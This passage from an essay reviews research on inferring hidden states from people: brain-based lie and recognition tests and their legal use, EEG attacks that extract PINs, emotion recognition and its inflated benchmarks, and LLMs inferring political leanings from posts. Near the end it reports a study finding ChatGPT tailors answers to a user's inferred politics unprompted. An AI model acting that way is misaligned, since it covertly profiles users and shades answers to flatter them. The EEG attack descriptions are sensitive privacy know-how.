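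5. If the probe also produces a clearly larger P300 than the irrelevant items, the examiner concludes that the person recognises it.

Laboratory studies often report accuracy above 90%. Murphy and Rissman describe one in which volunteers wore a video camera for four hours of ordinary life. The next day, the test correctly distinguished all 12 people who saw words related to their own activities from the 12 who saw only unrelated words.

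Accuracy can fall sharply when the irrelevant items also mean something to the suspect. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, had 60 people handle five kinds of valuables, including rings and watches, and instructed half of them to steal one. Because everyone had handled every item, the stolen one stood out less. The standard analysis caught only 50% of the thieves, while a neural network trained on other people's recordings caught 77%. Both methods cleared 97% of the innocent. The network did better, but the difference was only eight of the 30 thieves. Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, most accusations would be false if very few of the people tested were guilty.

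Innocent people may also recognise the probe, because they could have learned the details from a newspaper or from the police during questioning. The test detects recognition whatever its source. Murphy and Rissman cite an experiment in which people who knew what the thief was supposed to steal, but had stolen nothing, were almost indistinguishable from the thieves. A culprit who was drunk or panicking may never have noticed the detail used as the probe. One study found no loss of accuracy a month after a staged theft, but its probe was the stolen object itself, which people remember better than incidental details such as the colour of the carpet.

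A guilty person can try to defeat the test by secretly giving the irrelevant items some significance, so that the probe no longer stands out. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that examiners cannot observe purely mental countermeasures. *The effect of mental countermeasures* describes a newer version, the complex trial protocol, which resists such countermeasures better by separating recognition of the probe from the search for the target. Murphy and Rissman report that even with this version, detection fell from over 90% to just over 80% when participants had trained in one such strategy.

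The best published field results come from the technique's main promoter. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reported no errors in 76 tests, some of them about real crimes. Farwell's listed affiliation was a company, Brainwave Science. Some of the tests looked for knowledge peculiar to FBI agents or explosives experts, who have spent years learning it and recognise it easily, so it is much easier to detect than a suspect's memory of a room glimpsed once.

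fMRI can detect recognition too. In a 2010 experiment, people studied 200 faces and then saw them in a scanner among 200 new ones. A decoder distinguished faces they correctly recognised from faces they correctly judged to be new with 83% accuracy. But people misremember, and Murphy and Rissman argue that the limits on detecting true memories are partly biological. A better scanner cannot recover a detail that the brain never stored.

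### Lie detection with fMRI

The concealed information test doesn't require anyone to lie, but fMRI lie detection compares a person's blood oxygenation when she lies and when she tells the truth. In *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2005), Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take a ring or a watch and then deny taking either one. On average, several frontal areas were more active during the lies, probably because lying takes more mental effort. Answering a difficult question truthfully may also take effort, so the signal isn't specific to lying.

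For 28 of 31 new volunteers, the method correctly identified which of two objects they had taken. But every volunteer was lying about one of the objects, so the software only had to determine which. A later experiment by the same group included people with nothing to hide. The method flagged everyone who had taken part in a staged sabotage, but also two-thirds of those who hadn't. *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis et al., 2011) found that simple countermeasures cut accuracy from 100% to 33%.

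The leading court case is *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with health-care fraud, offered brain scans by the company Cephos as evidence that he had acted in good faith. When one of the first two scans indicated deception, the company attributed this to fatigue and scanned him again, with a favourable result. A federal court in Tennessee excluded the evidence in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, where volunteers lie on instruction and risk very little. Cephos's chief executive also conceded that the scan couldn't show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully.

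A New York court excluded similar evidence in *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), reasoning that judging a witness's credibility is the jury's job. Jurors are poor at spotting lies, so even an imperfect test could help them, but only if they knew how often it fails on people like the defendant. The laboratory studies don't provide that figure.

### Brain tests in police work

India has gone furthest in using brain recordings against suspects. Its brain electrical oscillation signature (BEOS) test also uses EEG, but the suspect sits silently and listens to statements about the crime. The software is supposed to detect "experiential knowledge", meaning memory of having done something rather than having heard about it.

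In 2008, a court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, relying partly on a BEOS test. Murphy and Rissman recount that the statements she heard included "I got arsenic from the shop" and "The sweets killed Udit". The investigators had based the statements on their own theory of the murder. Within six months, evidence from the same laboratory contributed to two more murder convictions. BEOS depends on distinguishing experience of an event from mere knowledge of it. The P300 test fails to make this distinction when innocent people know about the crime, and murder suspects usually do because they have heard the accusation against them.

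In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court restricted the use of brain-based tests, polygraphs and questioning under drugs. It held that forcing anyone to undergo them violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. The results are not admissible as evidence even if the person consents, but a court may admit material that the police discover with the help of a voluntary test, such as a weapon.

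The court distinguished these tests from blood samples, which the police may compel, by how investigators use the results. They compare a blood sample with other physical evidence, but they use these tests to learn what the suspect knows. This amounts to extracting testimony, even if she never speaks and her brain response is involuntary, like her blood type. The exception for discovered material is harder to defend because it gives the police a reason to seek consent from people in custody, who may fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

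*Selvi* is still the governing decision. The Supreme Court reaffirmed it in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), a case about questioning under drugs, and added that an accused person may ask for a test but has no automatic right to one. In August 2026, two people accused of leaking the papers for NEET, India's medical entrance examination, asked a Delhi court to let them take polygraph and "brain mapping" tests, according to Herald Goa's *NEET Paper Leak Accused Seek Polygraph, Brain Mapping Tests* (2026).

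Police elsewhere have mostly experimented with brain-based tests. Dubai's police announced in 2021 that a P300 test had helped them solve a murder. South Korea's Supreme Prosecutors' Office funded the study by Kim and colleagues. Japanese police use the concealed information test routinely, but they measure bodily responses such as sweating, not brain activity. In the United States, an Iowa judge considered Farwell's test in the appeal of Terry Harrington, who had been convicted of murder. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports, and the court did not rely on the test.

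### What consumer headsets give away

Companies sell EEG headsets for games and meditation. An app that receives the headset's raw signal and controls the screen could run a version of the concealed information test without telling the user, whereas suspects know when police test them. A UN report has warned that data from these headsets could end up in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

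In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested 28 students with a headset that cost a few hundred dollars. They flashed pictures, numbers or words on a screen for about 90 seconds and ranked the possible answers by the strength of the P300 each one evoked.

| Secret | First guess correct | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
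| First digit of a PIN | About 20% | 10–20% |
| Debit card | About 20% | 10–20% |
| Bank, from pictures of cash machines | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| Familiar face | About 20% | 10–20% |
| Area of residence | About 30% | 32% |
| Month of birth | Almost 60% | 43% |

The last column gives the approximate reduction in entropy for the best method overall, where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% means always knowing the answer. For the month, a 43% reduction leaves uncertainty equivalent to choosing among four equally likely months instead of twelve. For the PIN digit, the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among six to eight equally likely digits instead of ten.

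The conditions made the attack easier. The PIN was a random number the students had just memorised, and they knew they would have to enter its first digit. In the test of where they lived, they counted how often their own neighbourhood was highlighted. An earlier attempt with bank logos failed because the students recognised all of them. In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) later used a research-grade system to identify a person's real PIN among six candidates after 5 to 40 views of each. They first needed training data from that person, and picking one PIN out of six is far easier than finding it among 10,000.

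In the newest attack, which requires no pictures, Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues (2026) used a consumer headset to record the brain activity of 20 people as they spoke and heard single digits. In *BrainPhone*, the researchers report 88% accuracy for spoken digits and 86% for heard ones, where chance is 10%. They calculate that an attacker could recover a four-digit PIN about 60% of the time if errors on each digit were independent.

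These figures probably depend heavily on how the researchers split their data. They cut each spoken digit into 119 samples, less than a hundredth of a second apart, then pooled them and held out a fifth for testing. Samples from the same utterance could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which is known to inflate EEG scores. Mandal and colleagues accept that muscle activity probably helped with the spoken digits. They treat the heard digits as evidence that the headset also picks up information from the brain, but they split those recordings the same way. The heard-digit result would also be surprising because laboratory MEG identifies single heard words poorly once researchers remove the timing shortcuts.

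In a stricter test of one part of the system, a detector trained on the first half of a person's session found 77% of the utterances in the second half, with between five and six false alarms a minute. An app might therefore be able to tell when the wearer is speaking, but showing that it can tell which digits she says would require a test on whole utterances kept out of training.

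## Can machines tell what a person feels from the face, voice or body?

The equipment for estimating emotions is cheap and common. A phone has a camera and a microphone, and a watch can measure the pulse. Whether these signals are enough to tell what a person feels depends partly on what an emotion is, which psychologists dispute.

### Two theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory holds that a small number of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved to deal with particular challenges, and that each has a typical expression. In anger, for example, the brows draw together, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Angry people don't always make this face, because they may suppress it or follow local conventions about showing anger, which psychologists call display rules. Even so, on this theory the typical expression is a good guide to the feeling.

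The theory of constructed emotion treats "anger" as a name for a varied collection of episodes. A person's facial movements in each episode depend on the situation, the state of her body and her past experience. She might scowl in anger at a stranger who pushes in front of her and smile in anger at a manager who insults her. On this theory, the smile expresses anger as much as the scowl does, rather than masking it.

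Basic emotion theory and the theory of constructed emotion are less opposed than they sound. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) argue in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that the first is mainly about how emotions evolved and the second mainly about what causes them. But the theories have different implications for machines. If basic emotion theory is right, a decoder can learn typical expressions from some people and apply them to others, perhaps with a correction for display rules. If emotions are constructed, a better camera won't help much, because the missing information isn't in the face. The decoder would need to know the situation and the person, and it should do badly when either changes.

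In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) illustrates the second view with a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. Barrett chose the picture for its effect, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

### From a signal to an emotion

Many systems for reading faces build on the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible muscle movement a number, such as 4 for a lowered brow and 12 for a raised lip corner. Trained coders assign the numbers frame by frame, which is slow, so researchers have automated the task. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images,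 accuracy fell below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65.

This step only measures movement. A second step has to turn "lowered brow, tightened lips" into "angry", and the two theories disagree about that step. Some newer systems go straight from pixels to emotion words, but they still have to learn the connection from labelled examples, and the labels usually come from observers.

A neural network can convert a voice recording into numerical features and use them to estimate valence and activation (also called arousal). El-Tawil and colleagues note that activation shows mainly in how a person sounds, and valence mainly in the words they use.

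Bodily signals need more interpretation. Watches shine light into the skin to detect each heartbeat, and the time between beats varies more when the body is at rest. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how a Garmin watch uses this variation to estimate the balance between the nerves that prepare the body for action and those that calm it. Every three minutes, the watch converts the estimate into a stress score from 0 to 100. It gives no score while the wearer is moving, because exercise would look like stress. Other devices measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating. With EEG, researchers typically split the recording into segments a few seconds long, measure the signal in several frequency bands at each electrode, and train a classifier on the results.

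These programs output either a named emotion or a position on the valence and activation scales. Researchers often simplify the scales to "high" and "low", and where they put the boundary affects a program's measured accuracy. For the DEAP dataset, 32 volunteers watched music videos and rated each one from 1 to 9. In *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025) found seven different boundaries in published studies of DEAP. A program that always answers "high" is right 56.5% of the time if ratings above 5 count as high valence, and 72.2% of the time if ratings above 4 do.

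### How often people scowl when angry

The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues is the main challenge to reading emotions from faces. Its five contributors, who held opposing theoretical views, examined how people move their faces when something makes them angry, afraid or happy. The largest analysis they cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31.

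In a statement from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Waisman Center (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. She later put the figure at about 35% in Scientific American. By either estimate, a system that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

Much less is known about how often people scowl when they aren't angry. People also scowl when they concentrate, but most studies don't report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues list this rate as unknown. The rate matters a lot because most people are not angry most of the time. Suppose an office worker is angry for 20 minutes out of every 1,000 and scowls for 30% of that time, or 6 minutes. If she also scowls for 5% of the other 980 minutes, that adds 49 minutes. She would then be angry for only 6 of her 55 minutes of scowling, or about 11%.

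Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks and wrinkles beside the eyes, which supposedly shows real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy the fighters said they were.

These expressions seem dependable partly because researchers have relied heavily on posed faces, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It*. People who pose "anger" produce what they believe anger looks like. Even posed faces are less uniform when the instructions are richer. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, volunteers could copy photographs of all the typical expressions, but when they responded to scenarios, only happiness and surprise clearly produced the predicted face. *Professional actors demonstrate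 variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found moderate consistency for only three of 13 emotions.

Multiple-choice tests add to the impression that faces reveal emotions. When Western participants match a posed face to a word from a short list, they choose the expected word about 85% of the time. Barrett objects that the list leaves out answers such as confusion or stomach pain. When people can answer freely, they may describe a scowling face as sad, hungry or eager to be left alone. A classifier with seven emotion labels has the same limitation, since it has no label for someone who is scowling to read small print.

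### The reply from basic-emotion researchers

Basic-emotion researchers reply that their theory never required every angry person to scowl. Two of them, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, wrote in 2017 that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. They also think studies of six emotions and six standard faces miss most of what faces express.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this reply. Keltner was a co-author, and Cowen works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software. The team collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with their accounts of what they felt. The accounts contained 21 distinct kinds of feeling that English and Japanese speakers shared, and facial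 expressions predicted 12 of them.

The accuracy of the predictions depended on the number of faces. From one American's reaction, a model could predict how Americans on average felt about the video with a correlation of 0.26. For Japan, the correlation was 0.14. With enough viewers to average out individual differences, the correlations rose to about 0.70 for the United States and 0.80 for Japan. A film studio could learn a lot about an audience this way, but much less about any one viewer.

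The 0.26 compares that viewer's face with other people's reports, so it doesn't measure how well the model could predict her own feelings. Expressions did explain some of the variation in reported feeling, and about 70% of that explained variation was specific to the individual. But Cowen and colleagues couldn't tell how reliable each self-report was, so they leave open how accurately a face reveals one person's experience.

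A model trained on American faces could not predict Japanese viewers' feelings (correlation 0.01). Japanese participants moved their faces less, especially in joy and disgust. Adjusting for the usual intensity of each facial movement in each country raised the correlation to 0.67. This supports the idea that expressions have similar meanings in both countries and differ mainly in strength.

These results call for caution because participants were told to use their faces expressively so that others would understand them, which people don't usually do when watching videos alone, and because only 61 people took the Japanese survey. But I don't expect better data to show that a person's feelings can be read directly from the face. Cowen and colleagues also say that their results don't support versions of basic emotion theory in which facial movements diagnose a person's state.

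### Observers' opinions and speakers' own reports

Most published scores for emotion recognition measure agreement with observers. El-Tawil and colleagues, whose voice model matched observers far better than it matched the speakers themselves (see the first section), also tested valence, models that use only the words, and a collection of acted scenes. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Speech and target | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
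|---|---|---|
| Monologues, activation from voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Monologues, valence from voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Monologues, valence from words | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Acted scenes, activation from voice | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted scenes, valence from voice | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The acted scenes look much better, probably in part because those speakers rated themselves from their own recordings.

Large language models haven't closed this gap. From transcripts of the monologues, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation. Its valence scores were high on personally significant passages but about zero on trivial ones. The same model had judged which passages were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgments. If the pattern is real, it is a privacy concern, because the model does best on the subjects people care about most.

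Multimodal models, which can process video and sound as well as text, can also label emotions from a prompt alone. But *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that the company running such a model may later change it. An accuracy figure may therefore not stay valid for long.

In a pilot test for *EmoS* (2026), a collection of emotional videos, Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash both scored below 70% when choosing among six emotions and "neutral", so the researchers hired people to label the collection. The models' successors may do better, but a higher score would show closer agreement with the labellers, not with what the people in the videos felt. Engineers increasingly accept that this is a problem, and *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists variation between people and contexts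 among the field's central challenges.

### EEG on new people and new films

EEG might seem to avoid the problem of faked or suppressed expressions, and some reported scores are very high. One system scored 97.7% on SEED, a dataset in which 15 people watched film clips meant to make them feel positive, negative or neutral.

Several things can inflate such a score. One is putting neighbouring pieces of the same recording into both the training and the test data (see the first section). This is an easy mistake to make here, because a four-minute clip yields hundreds of short windows that all get the clip's label. The way researchers divide the DEAP data can move accuracy from about 50% to 90%, according to a study that Xu and Plataniotis (2026) cite in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*

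Testing on new people avoids this problem but leaves another. In SEED and a larger dataset called FACED, everyone watched the same clips, and the researchers decided in advance which emotion each clip should evoke. A decoder that recognises the brain's response to a particular clip, perhaps to its flashes and cuts, can give the right answer without detecting any emotion.

Xu and Plataniotis therefore tested three published decoders on new people watching clips that the final classifier hadn't seen in training. They also repeated the test after scrambling the emotion labels in the training data, which should have left nothing to learn. For positive versus negative clips in FACED, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

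| Decoder | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

When tested on new clips, two of the three decoders did about as well as after training on scrambled labels. The third, MSHCL, still did clearly better, so EEG probably contains some information about emotion that carries over between people. Even this test was lenient, because an earlier part of each decoder had already learned from all the clips, including the new ones.

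With scrambled labels, a decoder should score 50%, not 60%. The extra points arise because researchers save many versions of a decoder during training and report the one that does best on the test data. Suo, Wang and Li (2026) isolated this effect in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*. When they chose among 80 saved versions instead of five, one decoder's score rose by 6.2 points on the trials they used to choose. On other trials from the same session it fell by 1.2 points, a change small enough to be chance. When training and testing used recordings from different sessions, about a third to a half of that decoder's gain carried over to other trials, so the improvement is sometimes partly real.

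None of these SEED and FACED scores measures agreement with what the viewers said they felt. DEAP does use viewers' own ratings, and the results there are modest even when the decoder has been trained on data from the same people. Kukhilava and colleagues trained a well-known decoder on some of each person's trials and tested it on the rest. It identified valence correctly 59.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for always giving the most common answer. For arousal it scored 60.7%, below the 62.7% for always giving the most common answer.

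Feelings are even harder to infer in daily life. The volunteers in these datasets sat in front of a screen and watched material chosen for its emotional effect. A person at work talks, walks about and feels several things in an hour, without film clips to indicate when one feeling ends and another begins.

### Who gets misread

A decoder calibrated to American expressions will classify many Japanese faces as unemotional. Adjusting for intensity helps, but it requires knowing which group a person belongs to and having recordings from that group. Some differences may go beyond intensity. Barrett and colleagues describe studies in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly an expression of fear, as a threat.

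Software trained on observers' labels can also learn their prejudices. Some people's faces at rest resemble a scowl, and others tend to see them as angry and untrustworthy. Defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences. A model that learns from observers could consistently repeat this mistake. Race may matter too, since strangers were slightly better at labelling the emotions in social media posts when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race (see the first section). Cowen and colleagues found no racial bias in their own annotations of faces, but a commercial product trained on different data would need its own check.

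*Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists studies in which older adults' faces were less expressive than young adults', more expressive, or no different. Barrett and colleagues found no support for the idea that the standard facial expressions reliably show particular emotions in infants and toddlers, and at best weak support in people blind from birth. Some people have alexithymia, a difficulty in putting feelings into words, so a developer testing a decoder on them couldn't rely on their self-reports.

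### Stress, fatigue and change within one person

Wearables work outside the laboratory, but their sensors measure less than their labels suggest. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in students, includes two studies that compared Garmin's stress score with what wearers reported. In one, the score was associated with moderately and strongly positive moods, but not with agitated negative ones. In the other, the score barely predicted reported stress, and heart rate alone predicted it better.

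This makes sense if the watch is detecting bodily arousal, which rises in both excitement and distress. Adding more sensors won't necessarily distinguish the two. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and Barrett and colleagues found no bodily pattern that identified an emotion consistently across studies. The near-zero scores for self-reported activation also suggest that bodily arousal isn't the same as feeling aroused.

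Fatigue is a more promising target because researchers can check it against behaviour. A drowsy driver reacts slowly and her eyelids droop, whatever she says about how she feels. However, the evidence that EEG detectors work on new people comes from small groups. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) tests on drivers who were not in its training data, but its two datasets contain only 23 and 11 people.

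Comparing a person's measurements with her own earlier ones removes some of these difficulties. Her resting heart rate, the shape of her face and her usual expressiveness stay roughly the same from week to week, so a change in them is more informative than a difference from other people. A watch can reasonably report that her resting pulse has been higher than usual since Monday, but not whether the cause is anxiety, love or the onset of flu.

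Software can describe expressions, with some errors when conditions aren't good, and track bodily arousal. With calibration, it may also detect fatigue. Claims that it can identify a stranger's emotion are much weaker, and weaker still when an employer or school applies it to everyone, a use that EU law now largely bans. A single face or pulse reading doesn't justify treating someone as angry, afraid or dishonest.

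## Can political leanings be inferred from faces, online traces or conversation?

Political leanings tend to last, so software can collect evidence about them over months or years. Many people also openly say which party they support, which makes it easier for researchers to check the results.

### Facebook likes

The best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a personality-test app. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things the volunteers had liked, such as bands, shops and films. Most cells were empty, so the researchers compressed the columns into 100 scores that summarised which likes tended to go together. A simple statistical model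 then predicted each trait from those scores. For politics, they had the stated views of 9,752 people.

The model reportedly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. This figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which means that given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model ranks them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifying a single person is harder. If the model's scores form bell curves of equal width in the two parties and the parties are the same size, an AUC of 85% corresponds to classifying about 77% of people correctly.

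Few of the volunteers had likes that directly revealed their traits. The model worked because tastes and politics are correlated, and Lee and colleagues list several possible reasons. People befriend and live near others like themselves. Tastes also spread among friends, so a difference that began by chance can become typical of a whole group. A model can use these correlations without an explanation for them. In the Facebook data, for example, people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats.

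A person's contacts also give clues to their politics. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) describes a 2016 method that estimated Twitter users' politics from retweets and overlapping audiences. Hale (2022) estimated political leaning from people's non-political tweets and, optionally, the accounts they followed. The ground truth came from voting-advice quiz results that people had shared on Twitter. These results reflect people's views on policies, but those who share them are probably more interested in politics than most.

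### Language models and forum posts

These systems mostly had to learn from people whose politics the researchers already knew. Lee and colleagues tested whether LLMs could infer political leanings without such training. They used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that people can run on their own computers. For each text, the model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

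The texts came from Debate.org and Reddit. The Debate.org set contained 22,265 arguments by 3,511 users who had declared a party, from debates filed under 23 headings such as politics, religion and music. From Reddit, the researchers collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 users, excluding comments in the two partisan communities they had used to label these users. They combined each user's comments in a given community into one text. GPT-4o sorted the communities under the same 23 headings, and the researchers treated everything outside "politics" as general text.

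On a single general text, GPT-4o was only modestly better than chance, which is an F1 of 0.5. It did better when the researchers combined its guesses about all of a user's general texts:

| Website | One text | All of a user's texts | All of a user's texts, with a stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.670 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.722 |

The stricter filter was necessary because some of the "general" communities were plainly political, including MarchAgainstNazis, which GPT-4o had filed under society, and climateskeptics, under science. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise political texts, removed those it flagged, and repeated the test on half of the users. The Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722. The lower score is the better estimate of what non-political comments reveal, but it may still be too high, because the classifier's F1 on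 Reddit was only 0.67 and some political texts probably got through.

### Combining many weak guesses

Lee and colleagues combined the guesses in three ways. Suppose a model reads five texts by one user and labels three Democratic, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two Republican, with confidence 4 and 5.

- A majority vote ignores confidence, so the user comes out as a Democrat by three to two.
- A confidence-weighted average counts each label in proportion to its confidence. The Republican labels have 9 of the 13 points, so the user comes out as a Republican.
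- The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the user's highest confidence score. Here that leaves one text, with confidence 5, and the user is again a Republican.

In theory, even a simple majority vote can combine weak guesses into a more accurate one. If each of 25 guesses is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

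But texts by the same person aren't independent. A churchgoing Democrat who often writes about her faith may look Republican in one text after another, and reading more of them won't correct the mistake. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of the texts by six users in ten, but only 30% of the texts by the other four, whose interests are unusual for their party. Overall, it classifies 60% of texts correctly. Taking a majority vote over 25 texts from each user raises accuracy only to about 61% of users, because the vote is right for almost everyone in the larger group and wrong for almost everyone in the smaller one.

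In the Reddit results, the guesses about each user seem to be correlated rather than independent. Majority voting raised GPT-4o's score in the filtered test only from 0.578 to 0.613. Users had about 21 general texts each before the filtering, and 21 independent guesses of that quality would have given a score of about 0.77. For Llama, majority voting lowered the score slightly, perhaps because the model favoured one party whenever a text contained little evidence of the user's politics.

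Using the models' confidence helped much more. In the same test, the maximum-confidence method raised GPT-4o's score to 0.722 and Llama's to 0.745. It was the best method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text in the main analysis. On Reddit, it used an average of only 2.4 of the 21 general texts that GPT-4o read for each user. GPT-4o's guesses were close to chance when it reported the lowest confidence and scored above 0.8 when it reported the highest.

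So most of the improvement came from finding the two or three texts that revealed a user's political leanings. Hundreds of comments about gardening won't keep someone's politics private if she has also written one about vaccines.

### The most revealing topics

Politics was the most revealing topic, with a GPT-4o score of 0.750 per user on Debate.org and 0.829 on Reddit. Religion was close behind on Debate.org, at 0.742, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Economics and society were also revealing, but sports, music, fashion and films were much less so. Largely the same topics were revealing for both models, and the ranking was similar on both websites, although entertainment was more informative on Reddit. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the Reddit comments are newer and Americans' tastes have become more political.

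Topics tended to be more revealing when their language resembled that of political debates, or when the same people took part in both. GPT-4o was most confident about texts with words such as "abortion" in health debates, "climate" in science, "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" more than Republicans did, so the name alone was a clue. Both parties used "abortion" about equally often, so the model must have relied on what people wrote about it. Abortion is a political subject even when the debate is classed under health, so the results for music and cars are better evidence that harmless conversation reveals politics, although music was one of the less revealing topics.

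### Comparison with older classifiers

The LLMs' advantage over older methods was smaller than the main results suggest. Lee and colleagues trained several conventional classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. On general texts from Debate.org, the best classifier scored 0.612 per text, not significantly different from GPT-4o's 0.619. On Reddit, the scores were 0.579 and 0.606, respectively.

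The gap looks wider per user, partly because only GPT-4o's predictions were weighted by confidence. On general Reddit texts, GPT-4o scored 0.693 with this weighting, while the best conventional classifier scored 0.619 with plain majority voting. (Both are well below 0.799, apparently because each test set contained only about a fifth of a user's texts.) With majority voting, GPT-4o scored 0.642. Lee and colleagues explain that conventional classifiers don't produce confidence scores, but one they tested, logistic regression, outputs a probability that could have served the same purpose.

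The more important difference is convenience, since an LLM needs only a short prompt.

### Partisans, moderates and newer models

The Reddit users' labels came from approval in r/Conservative or r/democrats, and these users were unusually committed. They probably sound more like typical partisans than most voters do. GPT-4o's accuracy varied little with how popular their comments were, but even the users with the least popular comments had chosen to post in a partisan community.

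Earlier studies had the same problem. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2013), Cohen and Ruths found that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than could be expected for ordinary Twitter users, because of how researchers had chosen the people they tested on. Those studies used older classifiers, so the size of the error may not carry over to LLMs, but its cause does. The Debate.org users are a somewhat better sample because they only had to declare a party, and the score there was lower, although people who join a debating website aren't typical either.

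The models could also classify people only as Republicans or Democrats, so they would have given one of those labels to a moderate, a libertarian or someone with no interest in politics. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* similarly criticises earlier classifiers for not first filtering out non-political texts, which means they will assign a leaning even to a text such as a recipe. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media* tries to go beyond two categories, and warns that classifiers trained on labelled examples often fail to generalise.

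The results may not apply outside the United States, since a reference to Taylor Swift or Tesla could mean something different in a country with six parties. There is also some doubt about the Debate.org scores, because the debates were public and date from 2007 to 2018, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

There seems to be no comparable test of how accurately the models of 2026 infer political leanings, or of how accurately LLMs do so for moderates or for users in other countries. Newer models are better at most language tasks and may well score higher, but they can't infer political leanings from text that contains no sign of them.

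In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT changes its answers to suit a user's politics. They gave it invented users' opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects in new sessions. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the user with Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the one with Democratic opinions. ChatGPT can therefore act on a political inference that nobody asked it to make. The inference was easy, because most Americans could guess the party of someone who wants abortion to be illegal and puts gun rights first.

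*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a subtler design with 2,700 invented users in three countries. It varies their race, gender, age and education as well as their stated ideology, to separate a model's response to stated politics from its response to a stereotype. Because both studies use invented users, neither can measure how often a model is right about a real person's politics.

### Faces

It is more surprising that a photograph could reveal someone's politics than that their posts could, because posts contain opinions. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website. An open-source face-recognition program converted each tightly cropped face into 2,048 numbers. A simple model then learned how these numbers differed between self-described liberals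 and conservatives.

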